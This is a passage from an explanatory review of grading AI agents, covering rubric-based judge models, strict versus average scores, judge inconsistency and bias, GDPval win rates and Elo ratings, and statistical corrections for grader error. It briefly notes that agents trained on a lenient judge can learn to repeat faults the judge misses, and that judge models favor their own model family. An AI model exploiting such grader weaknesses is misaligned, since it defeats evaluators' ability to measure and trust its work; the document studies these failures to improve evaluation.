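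Gandalf's developers also created both test sets, and they based Gandalf's design on an earlier version of the banking rubrics. RewardKit, another team's judge that also works inside the agent's environment, is better evidence for the approach. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit had an F1 of 0.884 to Gandalf's 0.883, and it cost less. The general method therefore seems to matter more than the particular program.

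Gandalf's 9.2% error rate cannot be compared directly with the 7.9% of marks on which the two bankers disagreed, because only one banker can be wrong when they give opposite marks. If the reviewer had changed only those marks, the bankers' error rates would average about 4%, roughly half of Gandalf's.

### Over-accepting and over-rejecting

Dücker and colleagues call false passes on single criteria over-acceptance and false fails over-rejection. F1 gives both errors the same weight, but they affect training differently. An agent trained on the scores of a judge that over-accepts can learn to repeat the faults that the judge misses. Over-rejection may slow training, but it doesn't reward faults. Dücker and colleagues describe these effects but don't measure them.

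The balance of errors can change a score considerably even when F1 hardly moves. These figures follow from the published error counts, averaged over three passes:

| Judge and model | Over-accepted | Over-rejected | F1 | Criteria marked met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 115 | 111 | 0.864 | 66.4% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 22 | 266 | 0.849 | 56.4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 296 | 159 | 0.702 | 71.8% |

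The bankers' grading gives an average unweighted score of 66.3%. Changing Gandalf's model from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol would lower the average by ten points, even though the agents' work is the same and the difference in F1 between the two models could be due to chance. GPT-6.1-Sol is stricter and would be the safer choice for training, but Gemini 3 Flash is more balanced and gives a more accurate average, at least for these two agents.

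Changing the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. When the team gave Gandalf a document on banking conventions, its F1 did not measurably change, but it marked criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. Scores are therefore not comparable across a change of judge model or instructions, even if both versions are equally accurate.

### The average score and the strict score

A rubric can also produce a strict score, which multiplies the marks together, as Thinkingbox-Bench does with its checks, so a single unmet criterion makes the score zero. Wrong marks affect the strict score very differently from the average score, which is the share of criteria met. If a judge has a 92% chance of marking each of 104 criteria correctly, and its errors are independent, it will make about eight errors on a typical attempt, and the chance that all 104 marks are right is 0.92¹⁰⁴, or about 0.02%.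 If the agent met 66.3% of the criteria, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong about met and unmet criteria, the average score falls only to 63.7%, because many of the errors cancel out.

The strict verdict on that attempt will still almost certainly be correct, because the attempt has many faults and the judge needs to notice only one. But a deliverable that meets all 104 criteria would average about 92% and pass the strict test only 0.02% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because a real judge's errors cluster in difficult criteria. Even so, a strict score near zero on a long rubric may reflect the judge's errors as much as the agent's.

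*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for eight models on 842 tasks. Each task comes from a skill, a written set of instructions for one kind of work. The figures below are for criteria about the finished work, from runs in which the agent could read the skill. The last column is the average raised to the sixth power, which would be the strict score if every task had six equally hard, independent criteria.

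| Model | Average | Strict | Average to the sixth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.1% | 36.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Hy3 | 80.9% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.2% | 18.4% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.1% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.7% | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 12.6% | 11.8% |

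The best and worst models are 15.7 points apart on the average and 28.3 points apart on the strict score. Li and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a difference in ability that doesn't show in the average. However, the estimate in the last column is within three points of the strict score for seven of the eight models, so multiplication alone explains most of the widening. The exception is Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose strict score is 6.3 points below the estimate. Its strict score is also lower than Kimi K2.6's, although its average is higher. Its faults were probably spread over more tasks, so fewer tasks had none.

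The strict score also depends on rubric length. An agent that meets each criterion 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 94% of tasks with six criteria but only 35% of tasks with 104. Strict scores from benchmarks with different rubric lengths are therefore not comparable.

An all-or-nothing score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) grades research tasks with many small checks, and attempts that failed under its all-or-nothing rule still passed between 52% and 66% of the checks on average, depending on the agent. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an average full-pass rate below 1% on its hardest professional tasks, although an audit found faults in some of the graders. When so few attempts pass fully, the full-pass rate is of little use for comparing agents.

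The strict rule makes most sense when the rubric is short and every criterion is essential. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses this rule for its leaderboard because all its criteria are required. It also reports the average share of criteria met, which can be more useful for training because it rewards partial progress. According to Lau and colleagues, the investment-banking tasks in APEX-Agents typically have fewer than three criteria. With three criteria and a judge that is right about each one 92% of the time, perfect work would pass 78% of the time.

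Several benchmarks apply the strict rule only to the important criteria, much as FrontierCode does with its blockers. In *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the top two categories, "crux" and "critical", even if it misses minor ones. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, gives zero to any branch of the rubric where a critical criterion fails and averages the rest. These rules would separate the two banking deliverables that both scored 98.3. They also give the judge fewer chances to fail good work by mistake.

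BankerToolBench shows how much the choice of scoring rule can change the result. GPT-5.4, the best model Lau and colleagues tested, met just over half of the criteria by weight. On 16% of tasks, it scored above a threshold set to match deliverables that bankers rated as needing at most light edits. It met all the critical criteria on only 2% of tasks, so most deliverables above the threshold had at least one fault that should have ruled them out. Some of those faults may be the judge's errors, since it was right on 88.2% of marks in a comparison with bankers. If a rubric had 20 critical criteria and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would pass a deliverable that met them all about 8% of the time.

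### Verdicts that change on the same input

MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use external tools to answer questions, has one judge model for all its tasks. The judge compares each answer with a list of factual claims. While auditing official graders, Zhang and colleagues gave it answers that they knew to be right or wrong on 500 tasks:

- When they submitted identical input twice, with the temperature set to zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks (14.4%).
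- A correct paraphrase of the reference answer failed on 47 tasks.
- The reference claims themselves, copied word for word, did not get full marks on 25 tasks.
- The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. Values that were 4% off failed on 100 tasks, and values that were 6% off passed on 40.

The 72 changes would partly cancel out in an agent's overall score. If each was equally likely to raise or lower the score, regrading the same 500 answers would typically move it by one or two points. The other errors don't cancel. An agent that words its answers unusually will keep losing points, and repeating the grading won't reveal the error. Software can apply a 5% tolerance exactly, so there is little reason to leave that comparison to a language model. In *CAP*, the judge extracts the number from the answer and a program checks whether it is in range.

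A long rubric can keep the average score very stable even if individual marks change between runs. The BankerToolBench judge's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4% across repeated runs. This stability doesn't show that the marks are right, because a judge can make the same error every time.

Changing the judge model can also change the ranking of the agents. *Bank-World* (2026) graded agents on 25 multi-turn banking tasks with two judges. Claude Opus had the highest average score when the GPT model Sol was the judge, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus was the judge. Any bias Opus had toward its own work was evidently not enough to keep it in first place. The differences between the agents were too small to rank them with confidence under either judge.

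### How closely judges agree with people

Several studies from 2026 report that judge models apply rubrics nearly as people do. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, the judge and the human graders agreed on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89 for criteria and 0.94 for whether the whole task succeeded. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas between 0.84 and 0.92 for subgoals. In *ClawTrack*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a judge scored how well agents worked at each turn and had a kappa of 0.85 with people. If these figures hold in general, a judge can replace an expert who would need hours to grade each attempt.

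These results are less convincing because of how each study measured agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises kappa because people and judges are most likely to differ on those cases. In *iPrefBench*, two annotators each graded a different half of the 100 attempts, so the study can't show how often people would have disagreed with each other.

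Wu and colleagues compared people with each other on only 50 turns from 25 tasks. In their benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rubrics, based on 40 examples by experts, and judged the agents. It was also one of the agents, and ranked first for consistency on text tasks. As a check, the researchers regraded the same trajectories with three other judge models and found an average correlation of 0.81 between judges. That is reassuring about the rubrics, but scores can correlate well even if one judge adds a little to every score for its own model.

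Other studies found lower agreement. *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers software design and had two reviewers mark 852 criteria without seeing each other's marks or the judges'. A single judge agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people graded blind, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.60 to 0.70. In *LexRubric* (2026), which grades models' answers to legal tasks, the judge's average kappa with three legal experts was 0.59.

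A kappa of 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is poor, because people may agree no better with each other:

| Study | Judge and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | 0.89 | No shared attempts |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.69–0.82 |
| *SLR-Eval* | 0.74 | About 0.75 |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | 0.60–0.70 | 0.62 |

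The 0.75 for *SLR-Eval* is calculated from the two reviewers' published marks. In every row with both figures, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Agreement probably depends more on how clear the criteria are and how much judgment the work requires than on the judge. This supports using judge models, but it also means some rubrics are too vague for anyone to apply consistently. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* deals with this by reporting no numerical conclusions for the two qualities with low agreement.

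The judge models in *SLR-Eval* were also stricter than the human reviewers. The two reviewers marked 27.7% and 32.3% of the criteria as met, while a panel of judge models marked 22.4%. An agent's average score would therefore be between 5 and 10 points lower with the panel.

The choice of agents limits these results too. The attempts in BankerVerifierBench came from two models that are now well behind the best, and whose faults may be easier to find than a stronger agent's. Dücker and colleagues used only one attempt per task and did not test how their results would change with other agents.

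A judge model and a person can also agree on the marks when the rubric is missing a criterion, because neither of them marks it. In the SkillForgeBench study, two experts rated the rubrics about 4.5 out of 5 on average for qualities such as relevance and coverage. These ratings are useful evidence about the criteria, but the experts were reviewing the rubrics rather than deciding whether they would use the work being graded.

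Separately from the rubrics, Lau and colleagues had bankers rate how close each deliverable was to something they would send to a senior colleague. The bankers rated none as ready to send. Lau and colleagues warn that even a deliverable with a score above 95 may not be ready for a client.

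## Comparing two deliverables and reporting a win rate

A rubric writer has to decide in advance what makes a deliverable good. An evaluator can avoid this by showing a grader two deliverables for the same task and asking which is better. The grader can then consider anything that matters. The usual metric is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an agent wins.

### How GDPval compares models with professionals

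OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and speaker. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation.

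Experts from the task's occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes have guessed the source of a deliverable despite the missing labels, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

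Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the professional's. This figure counts ties as wins, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% rather than 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost the other 52.4% of its comparisons, and its score would be below 47.6% if a tie counted as half a win.

Experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

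agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The experts' average agreement was 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, excluding 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably. The five-point difference is larger than it looks because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The experts are 20.8 points above 50%, and the automated grader is 15.7 points above it.

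Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The automated grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which belong to the same family as the grader.

### Why a win rate is not a success rate

A maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch applies a minimum standard, but judging which of two deliverables is better doesn't require one. Suppose agents A and B do the same ten tasks, and for each task a manager judges which deliverable is better and whether each is usable.

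| Number of tasks | A's work | B's work | Manager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Usable | Usable | A |
| 2 | Unusable | Usable | B |
| 3 | Unusable | Unusable | A |
| 1 | Unusable | Unusable | Neither |

An agent can win most comparisons against another agent and still have a lower success rate. For example, if agent A wins seven comparisons with agent B, loses two and ties one, its win rate is 75% with the tie counted as half. A's success rate could still be 40% and B's 60%. A's work might simply be better presented, and presentation decides the comparison when both deliverables are usable or neither is. A's win rate would also fall against a stronger opponent, even if A's work stayed the same.

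In GDPval, by contrast, the win rate seems to understate how much of the work was usable. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic, about 48% as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% as better than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about 82% were usable. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every deliverable that won or tied was usable.

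The distinction changes the estimated time savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by reviewing GPT-5's work and redoing every task on which it lost. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average and doing the task took 404, so the professional would work only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5. By the same calculation, a professional who redid only the 18% of tasks with unfit work would be about 2.2 times as fast, although some of the accepted work would be weaker than their own.

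### Turning comparisons into an Elo rating

A separate win rate for every pair of agents soon becomes unmanageable, so evaluators often combine the results into one rating per agent. The best-known scale is Elo, which comes from chess. It links the ratings of agents A and B, written R_A and R_B, to the chance that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

With equal ratings, each agent has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated agent a 64% chance, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Inverting the formula gives the rating gap for a win rate w as 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)), so agent A's 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of 191 points.

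To rate many agents, a program searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most likely, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It can use results against shared opponents to rank two agents that were never compared directly.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the evaluator has to fix the scale by giving one agent or group a chosen rating. Ratings from scales fixed in different ways are not comparable. The Elo version of GDPval described below has changed its scale more than once. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led an early version with 1428 points. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a new version replaced that scale in June 2026. The current leader has 1866 points on a different scale, so the difference of 438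 doesn't measure progress since GPT-5.2.

A single rating per agent also works only if the agents have a consistent order. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce those results. The ranking can depend on the mix of tasks too. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 did best, so a benchmark with more plain-text tasks might have ranked GPT-5 above Claude Opus 4.1.

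### GDPval-AA, with judge models instead of experts

To avoid the cost of expert comparisons, Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the procedure:

1. Each agent works in the same scaffold, with a command line and web search, and has up to 250 turns to submit its files.
2. A program chooses two models' submissions for the same task. It spreads these matches evenly at first, then favors models with similar ratings.
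3. The program labels the submissions A and B at random and converts most files to text and images.
4. One judge model decides which submission is better. The program draws it from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
5. The program fits ratings to all the results, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

The fifth step uses a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for judges who sometimes choose the weaker submission. Like other grading errors, these wrong choices shrink the gaps between agents, and the correction widens them again. But Artificial Analysis estimates the judges' reliability from earlier GDPval-AA judgments by the same kinds of judge, so the estimate can't reveal a bias that all of them share.

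On November 26, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a 95% margin of 25 to 27 points. A nine-point lead gives Claude Opus 5.5 only a 51% chance of winning a comparison with Muse Wonder Full, so the top three are effectively tied.

The methodology reports no check of these verdicts against human experts. The closest evidence is OpenAI's 65.7% agreement figure, but that is for a different judge, which compared models' work with professionals' work. Choosing between the work of two strong models may be harder. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), the academic Ethan Mollick criticized the June version for relying on AI judges and for an unclear human rating. Artificial Analysis has since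 dropped GDPval-AA from its overall Intelligence Index but still publishes it separately.

### Biases towards position, length and family

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judge models often agreed with people but favored longer answers, their own output and answers shown in certain positions. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as early work on these biases. Researchers have since measured all three in newer judges.

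Swapping the two answers and asking the judge again tests for position bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this with five judges on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that a user had already voted on. The share of pairs for which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders ranged from 78.5% (GPT-6 Luna) to 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5).

Position can matter much more when the answers are similar. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles, each roughly the same fraction of its article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judges mostly favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving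 the article often changed which position had the advantage.

Some judges, when position affects their verdict, nearly always favor the same position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position in both orders for only one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. Among 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A small difference doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because a judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others can also have a difference of zero.

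Zarei and colleagues tested the effect of length on the same articles. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models rewrite each summary to close to 10% of the article's length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The original 74% may not have been entirely due to bias, since a longer summary may contain more useful information.

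A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because that family's answers may win by being better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Four open models from different families judged answers to 194 prompts, including answers by a sibling model but never their own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0%, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both judges favored their own family by 7.6 points.

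A simpler method would have compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. It would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, but these estimates are distorted by answer quality. Qwen's is too high because its answers were stronger, and Yi's is too low because its answers were weaker. With the better method, all four families showed a preference, of between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Judges also found text from other models in their family more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This suggests that judges may partly be rewarding familiar writing, but it doesn't prove the cause.

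Those models date from 2024, and newer judges give mixed results. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored their own company's models more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored its own company's models less than the voters did, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only judge that had also written summaries. A judge's preference can also extend beyond its own model family. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favor models that learned from data generated by the judge or a related model, a bias that is harder to detect.

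The choice of judge can change a ranking considerably. Han and Kim ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and again by the human votes. The last column below, calculated from their correlations, gives the number of chatbot pairs, out of 36, that the two rankings order differently. A random ranking would differ on about 18.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Pairs in a different order |
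|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge, but its ranking of the chatbots matched people's less closely than Claude Haiku 4.5's did. Han and Kim point out that this doesn't make its verdicts less correct, because the votes record what users preferred. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that where correct answers are available, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is a reason for more confidence in comparisons, but the evidence doesn't directly cover work such as a slide deck, which has no single correct answer.

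### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, so that neither agent benefits from its position. Recording a tie loses little accuracy, because one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict from the first order matched the reference on 47% to 51% of the pairs with conflicting verdicts and 60% to 69% of the rest.

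However, judging both orders doubles the number of judgments and can leave few clear results. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs. These were counted as ties, which also erased any real preference. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion before deciding. They measured only consistency, so the new verdicts may not be closer to human ones.

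GDPval-AA instead assigns the order at random and judges each pair once. This is fair to both agents on average, but it adds noise and pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose position decides the result in 20% of an agent's comparisons and the agent wins 70% of the rest. Its measured win rate is then 66%, and its apparent lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 115.

Using several judges reduces the effect of a bias that only one of them has. Awuni and colleagues found an average bias of 6.7 points among older judges. If Claude Opus 5 favored Anthropic's models by that much and decided a third of the comparisons, those models' win rates would rise by about 2.2 points. Near a 50% win rate, that equals about 15 Elo points, more than the gap between first and second place on GDPval-AA. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement of this bias for that panel.

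A panel can't remove a bias that its members share, and poor judges can outvote good ones. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges ranked four pairs of chatbots in a different order than people did, twice as many as either of the two best judges alone. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges voted on 1,460 pairs of answers. When all twelve agreed, the human voter agreed with them 60.6% of the time. Each pair had only one human voter, so some of that disagreement probably comes from unusual votes.

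Length control works for summaries because a program can count the words and trigger a rewrite. It suits a spreadsheet or a legal memo less well, because a shorter deliverable may omit something the client needs. Adjusting for length could therefore also remove a real difference in quality.

Hiding who wrote an answer has similar limits. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced judge models' preference for their own answers by replacing a few words with synonyms, but the preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. They suggest that judges can recognize their own work by its content as well as its wording.

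### Presentation, usefulness and rare serious errors

Comparisons can capture qualities that are hard to write into a test. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check the layout. The share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. A script that checked only the numbers in those files would probably have missed the improvement. Comparisons also have no fixed ceiling, because evaluators can replace an opponent that has become too easy to beat.

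A win rate combines these qualities without showing how much each contributed. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude's losses were most often due to not fully following the instructions, while GPT-5's were mainly due to formatting. Someone who can fix the layout but not the calculations might prefer GPT-5, even though its win rate was almost nine percentage points lower.

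Every loss also counts the same in a win rate, whether the agent's slides were slightly plainer or its advice was dangerous. The experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is at most about 2% of all its deliverables, not counting any such errors in work that won. If GPT-5 had won all of those comparisons, its win rate would have risen by less than two percentage points, or about 13 Elo points. The margin of error for the leaders on GDPval-AA is twice as large, so an evaluator who wants to know how often an agent makes dangerous mistakes has to count them separately.

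## Estimating a grader's errors and correcting the score

Scripts, unit tests and judge models all make mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show how many. An evaluator can estimate a grader's error rates by having people label a sample of attempts, then use those rates to correct the score. An evaluator can also test a grader before running any agent, by giving it attempts known to be right or wrong.

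### Labeling a sample of attempts

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, and a script passes 610 of the attempts. The evaluator picks 100 passes and 100 fails at random, mixes them, and asks human labelers to decide whether each attempt completed the task. The labelers don't see the script's verdicts, which could influence theirs. They find that 93 of the 100 passes and 8 of the 100 fails completed the task.

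Scaling the labels up to all 1,000 attempts gives about 567 real successes among the passes and 31 among the fails, so the true success rate is about 60%. The script accepted 567 of the 598 real successes (95%) and 43 of the 402 real failures (11%). The scaling is necessary because fails make up half of the sample but only 39% of all attempts. Calculated directly from the 200 labels, these two rates would be 92% and 7%.

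These estimates have margins of error. The share of real successes could be anywhere from 86% to 97% among the attempts the grader passed, and from 4% to 15% among those it failed. With both margins combined, the estimated true success rate on these 1,000 attempts is 60%, give or take about 4 points.

Labeling only the passes or only the fails gives a misleading correction. Checking only the fails would show that 8% were wrong and raise the score from 61% to 64%, while checking only the passes would lower it to 57%. The audit by Dong and colleagues has this limitation because it covered only recorded failures.

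A simple random sample avoids this problem but may contain very few cases of the rarer outcome. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses a judge model to check whether the simulated user behaved properly. In a sample of 100 conversations, a human annotator failed the simulated user in only 10, and the judge had passed 6 of those. The judge agreed with the annotator on 77% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.14. With only 10 failures in the sample, the judge's false-pass rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

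Leaving out difficult attempts makes a grader look more accurate than it is. If a grader is right on 98% of clear attempts and 75% of borderline ones, and 30% of attempts are borderline, it is right on 91% of all attempts. A study that kept only the clear attempts would report 98%. Im kept the difficult cases. Two annotators independently labeled three aspects of 120 attempts and had to settle 80 of the 360 labels by discussion. When Im repeated the analysis without those 80 labels, every main conclusion held.

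The sample should also cover many tasks. A script that misgrades one attempt at a task will often misgrade every similar attempt, so 200 labels from 20 tasks contain much less information than 200 labels from 200 tasks.

Judge models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is not a substitute for human labels. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this kind of calculation on panels made from a single judge model. On one dataset, the calculated accuracy differed from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points. Accounting for the correlation between errors reduced the difference to 0.8 points.

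### The correction formula

If θ is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader accepts and f the share of real failures that it accepts, the observed score is θ × s + (1 − θ) × f. Solving this for θ gives

true success rate = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

If the observed score is 61%, f is 10% and s is 95%, the corrected score is 0.51 / 0.85, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to scores from judge models.

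The formula can give impossible results, such as a negative success rate when the observed score is 5% and f is 10%. This usually means that f is lower for this agent than the estimate from the labels. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%.

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because s and f are themselves estimates. Write p for the observed score, n for the number of graded attempts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labeled successes and failures. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give

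standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)

Dividing by s − f magnifies every source of error. The table shows the effect for an agent with a true success rate of 60%, using 500 graded attempts, 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures.

| Successes accepted (s) | Failures accepted (f) | Observed score | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 61% | ±6 points |
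| 90% | 30% | 66% | ±11 points |
| 80% | 40% | 64% | ±18 points |
| 70% | 50% | 62% | ±40 points |

The four observed scores are close together, so they give no hint of which grader is reliable.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the judge for the agents' own attempts accepted 32 of 44 successes (73%) and 2 of 56 failures (4%), so it gave a score of 34% where people gave 44%. If the same judge scored another agent at 50%, the corrected rate would be 67%. But with only 44 labeled successes, s, the share of successes the judge accepts, could be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The corrected rate would be 85% at the low end of that range and 58% at the high end.

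If people have to label 200 attempts anyway, the evaluator could ignore the grader and report the success rate on those 200. At a true rate of 60%, the margin would be about 7 points, slightly wider than in the first row of the table but narrower than in the others. The grader's advantage is that it can cheaply grade many more attempts. With unlimited graded attempts, the margin in the first row falls to about 4 points.

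Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats human labels alone. Even with unlimited attempts, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to help. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only for agents with true success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

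The correction worked as intended in the paper's tests, which used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six chatbots, with a tenth of the human votes as labels. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing which attempts to label. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues recommend

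labeled failures / labeled successes ≈ (1 − p)/p × √[f / (1 − s)]

For the grader with s at 95% and f at 10%, the evaluator should label roughly equal numbers of successes and failures when the observed score is 61%. At a score of 90%, the evaluator should label about six successes for every failure, because the result then depends mostly on how often the grader rejects successful attempts. The evaluator can't know which attempts succeeded before labeling them, but can get close to the desired mix by drawing more from the grader's passes or fails.

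### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all attempts − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label a random 100 attempts and count 58 successes. The judge passes 64 of those 100, but 66% of all attempts. The sample was apparently slightly harder than average, so the estimate should be a little above 58%. The original method sets λ to 1, which adds the full 2-point difference and gives 60%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to the value that minimizes the estimate's uncertainty. For a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, λ would be about 0.64, which gives 59.3%.

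PPI++ works better than the correction formula when the judge is poor. As s and f approach each other, λ approaches zero and the PPI++ estimate relies mostly on the human labels, while the correction formula divides by s − f, which is close to zero.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labeled attempts have a different true success rate from the ones being scored, as they might if the labels came from an older agent. The correction formula remains valid in that case if s and f have not changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes both error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and an extension lets the judge's accuracy vary between kinds of output.

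### Error rates measured on another agent

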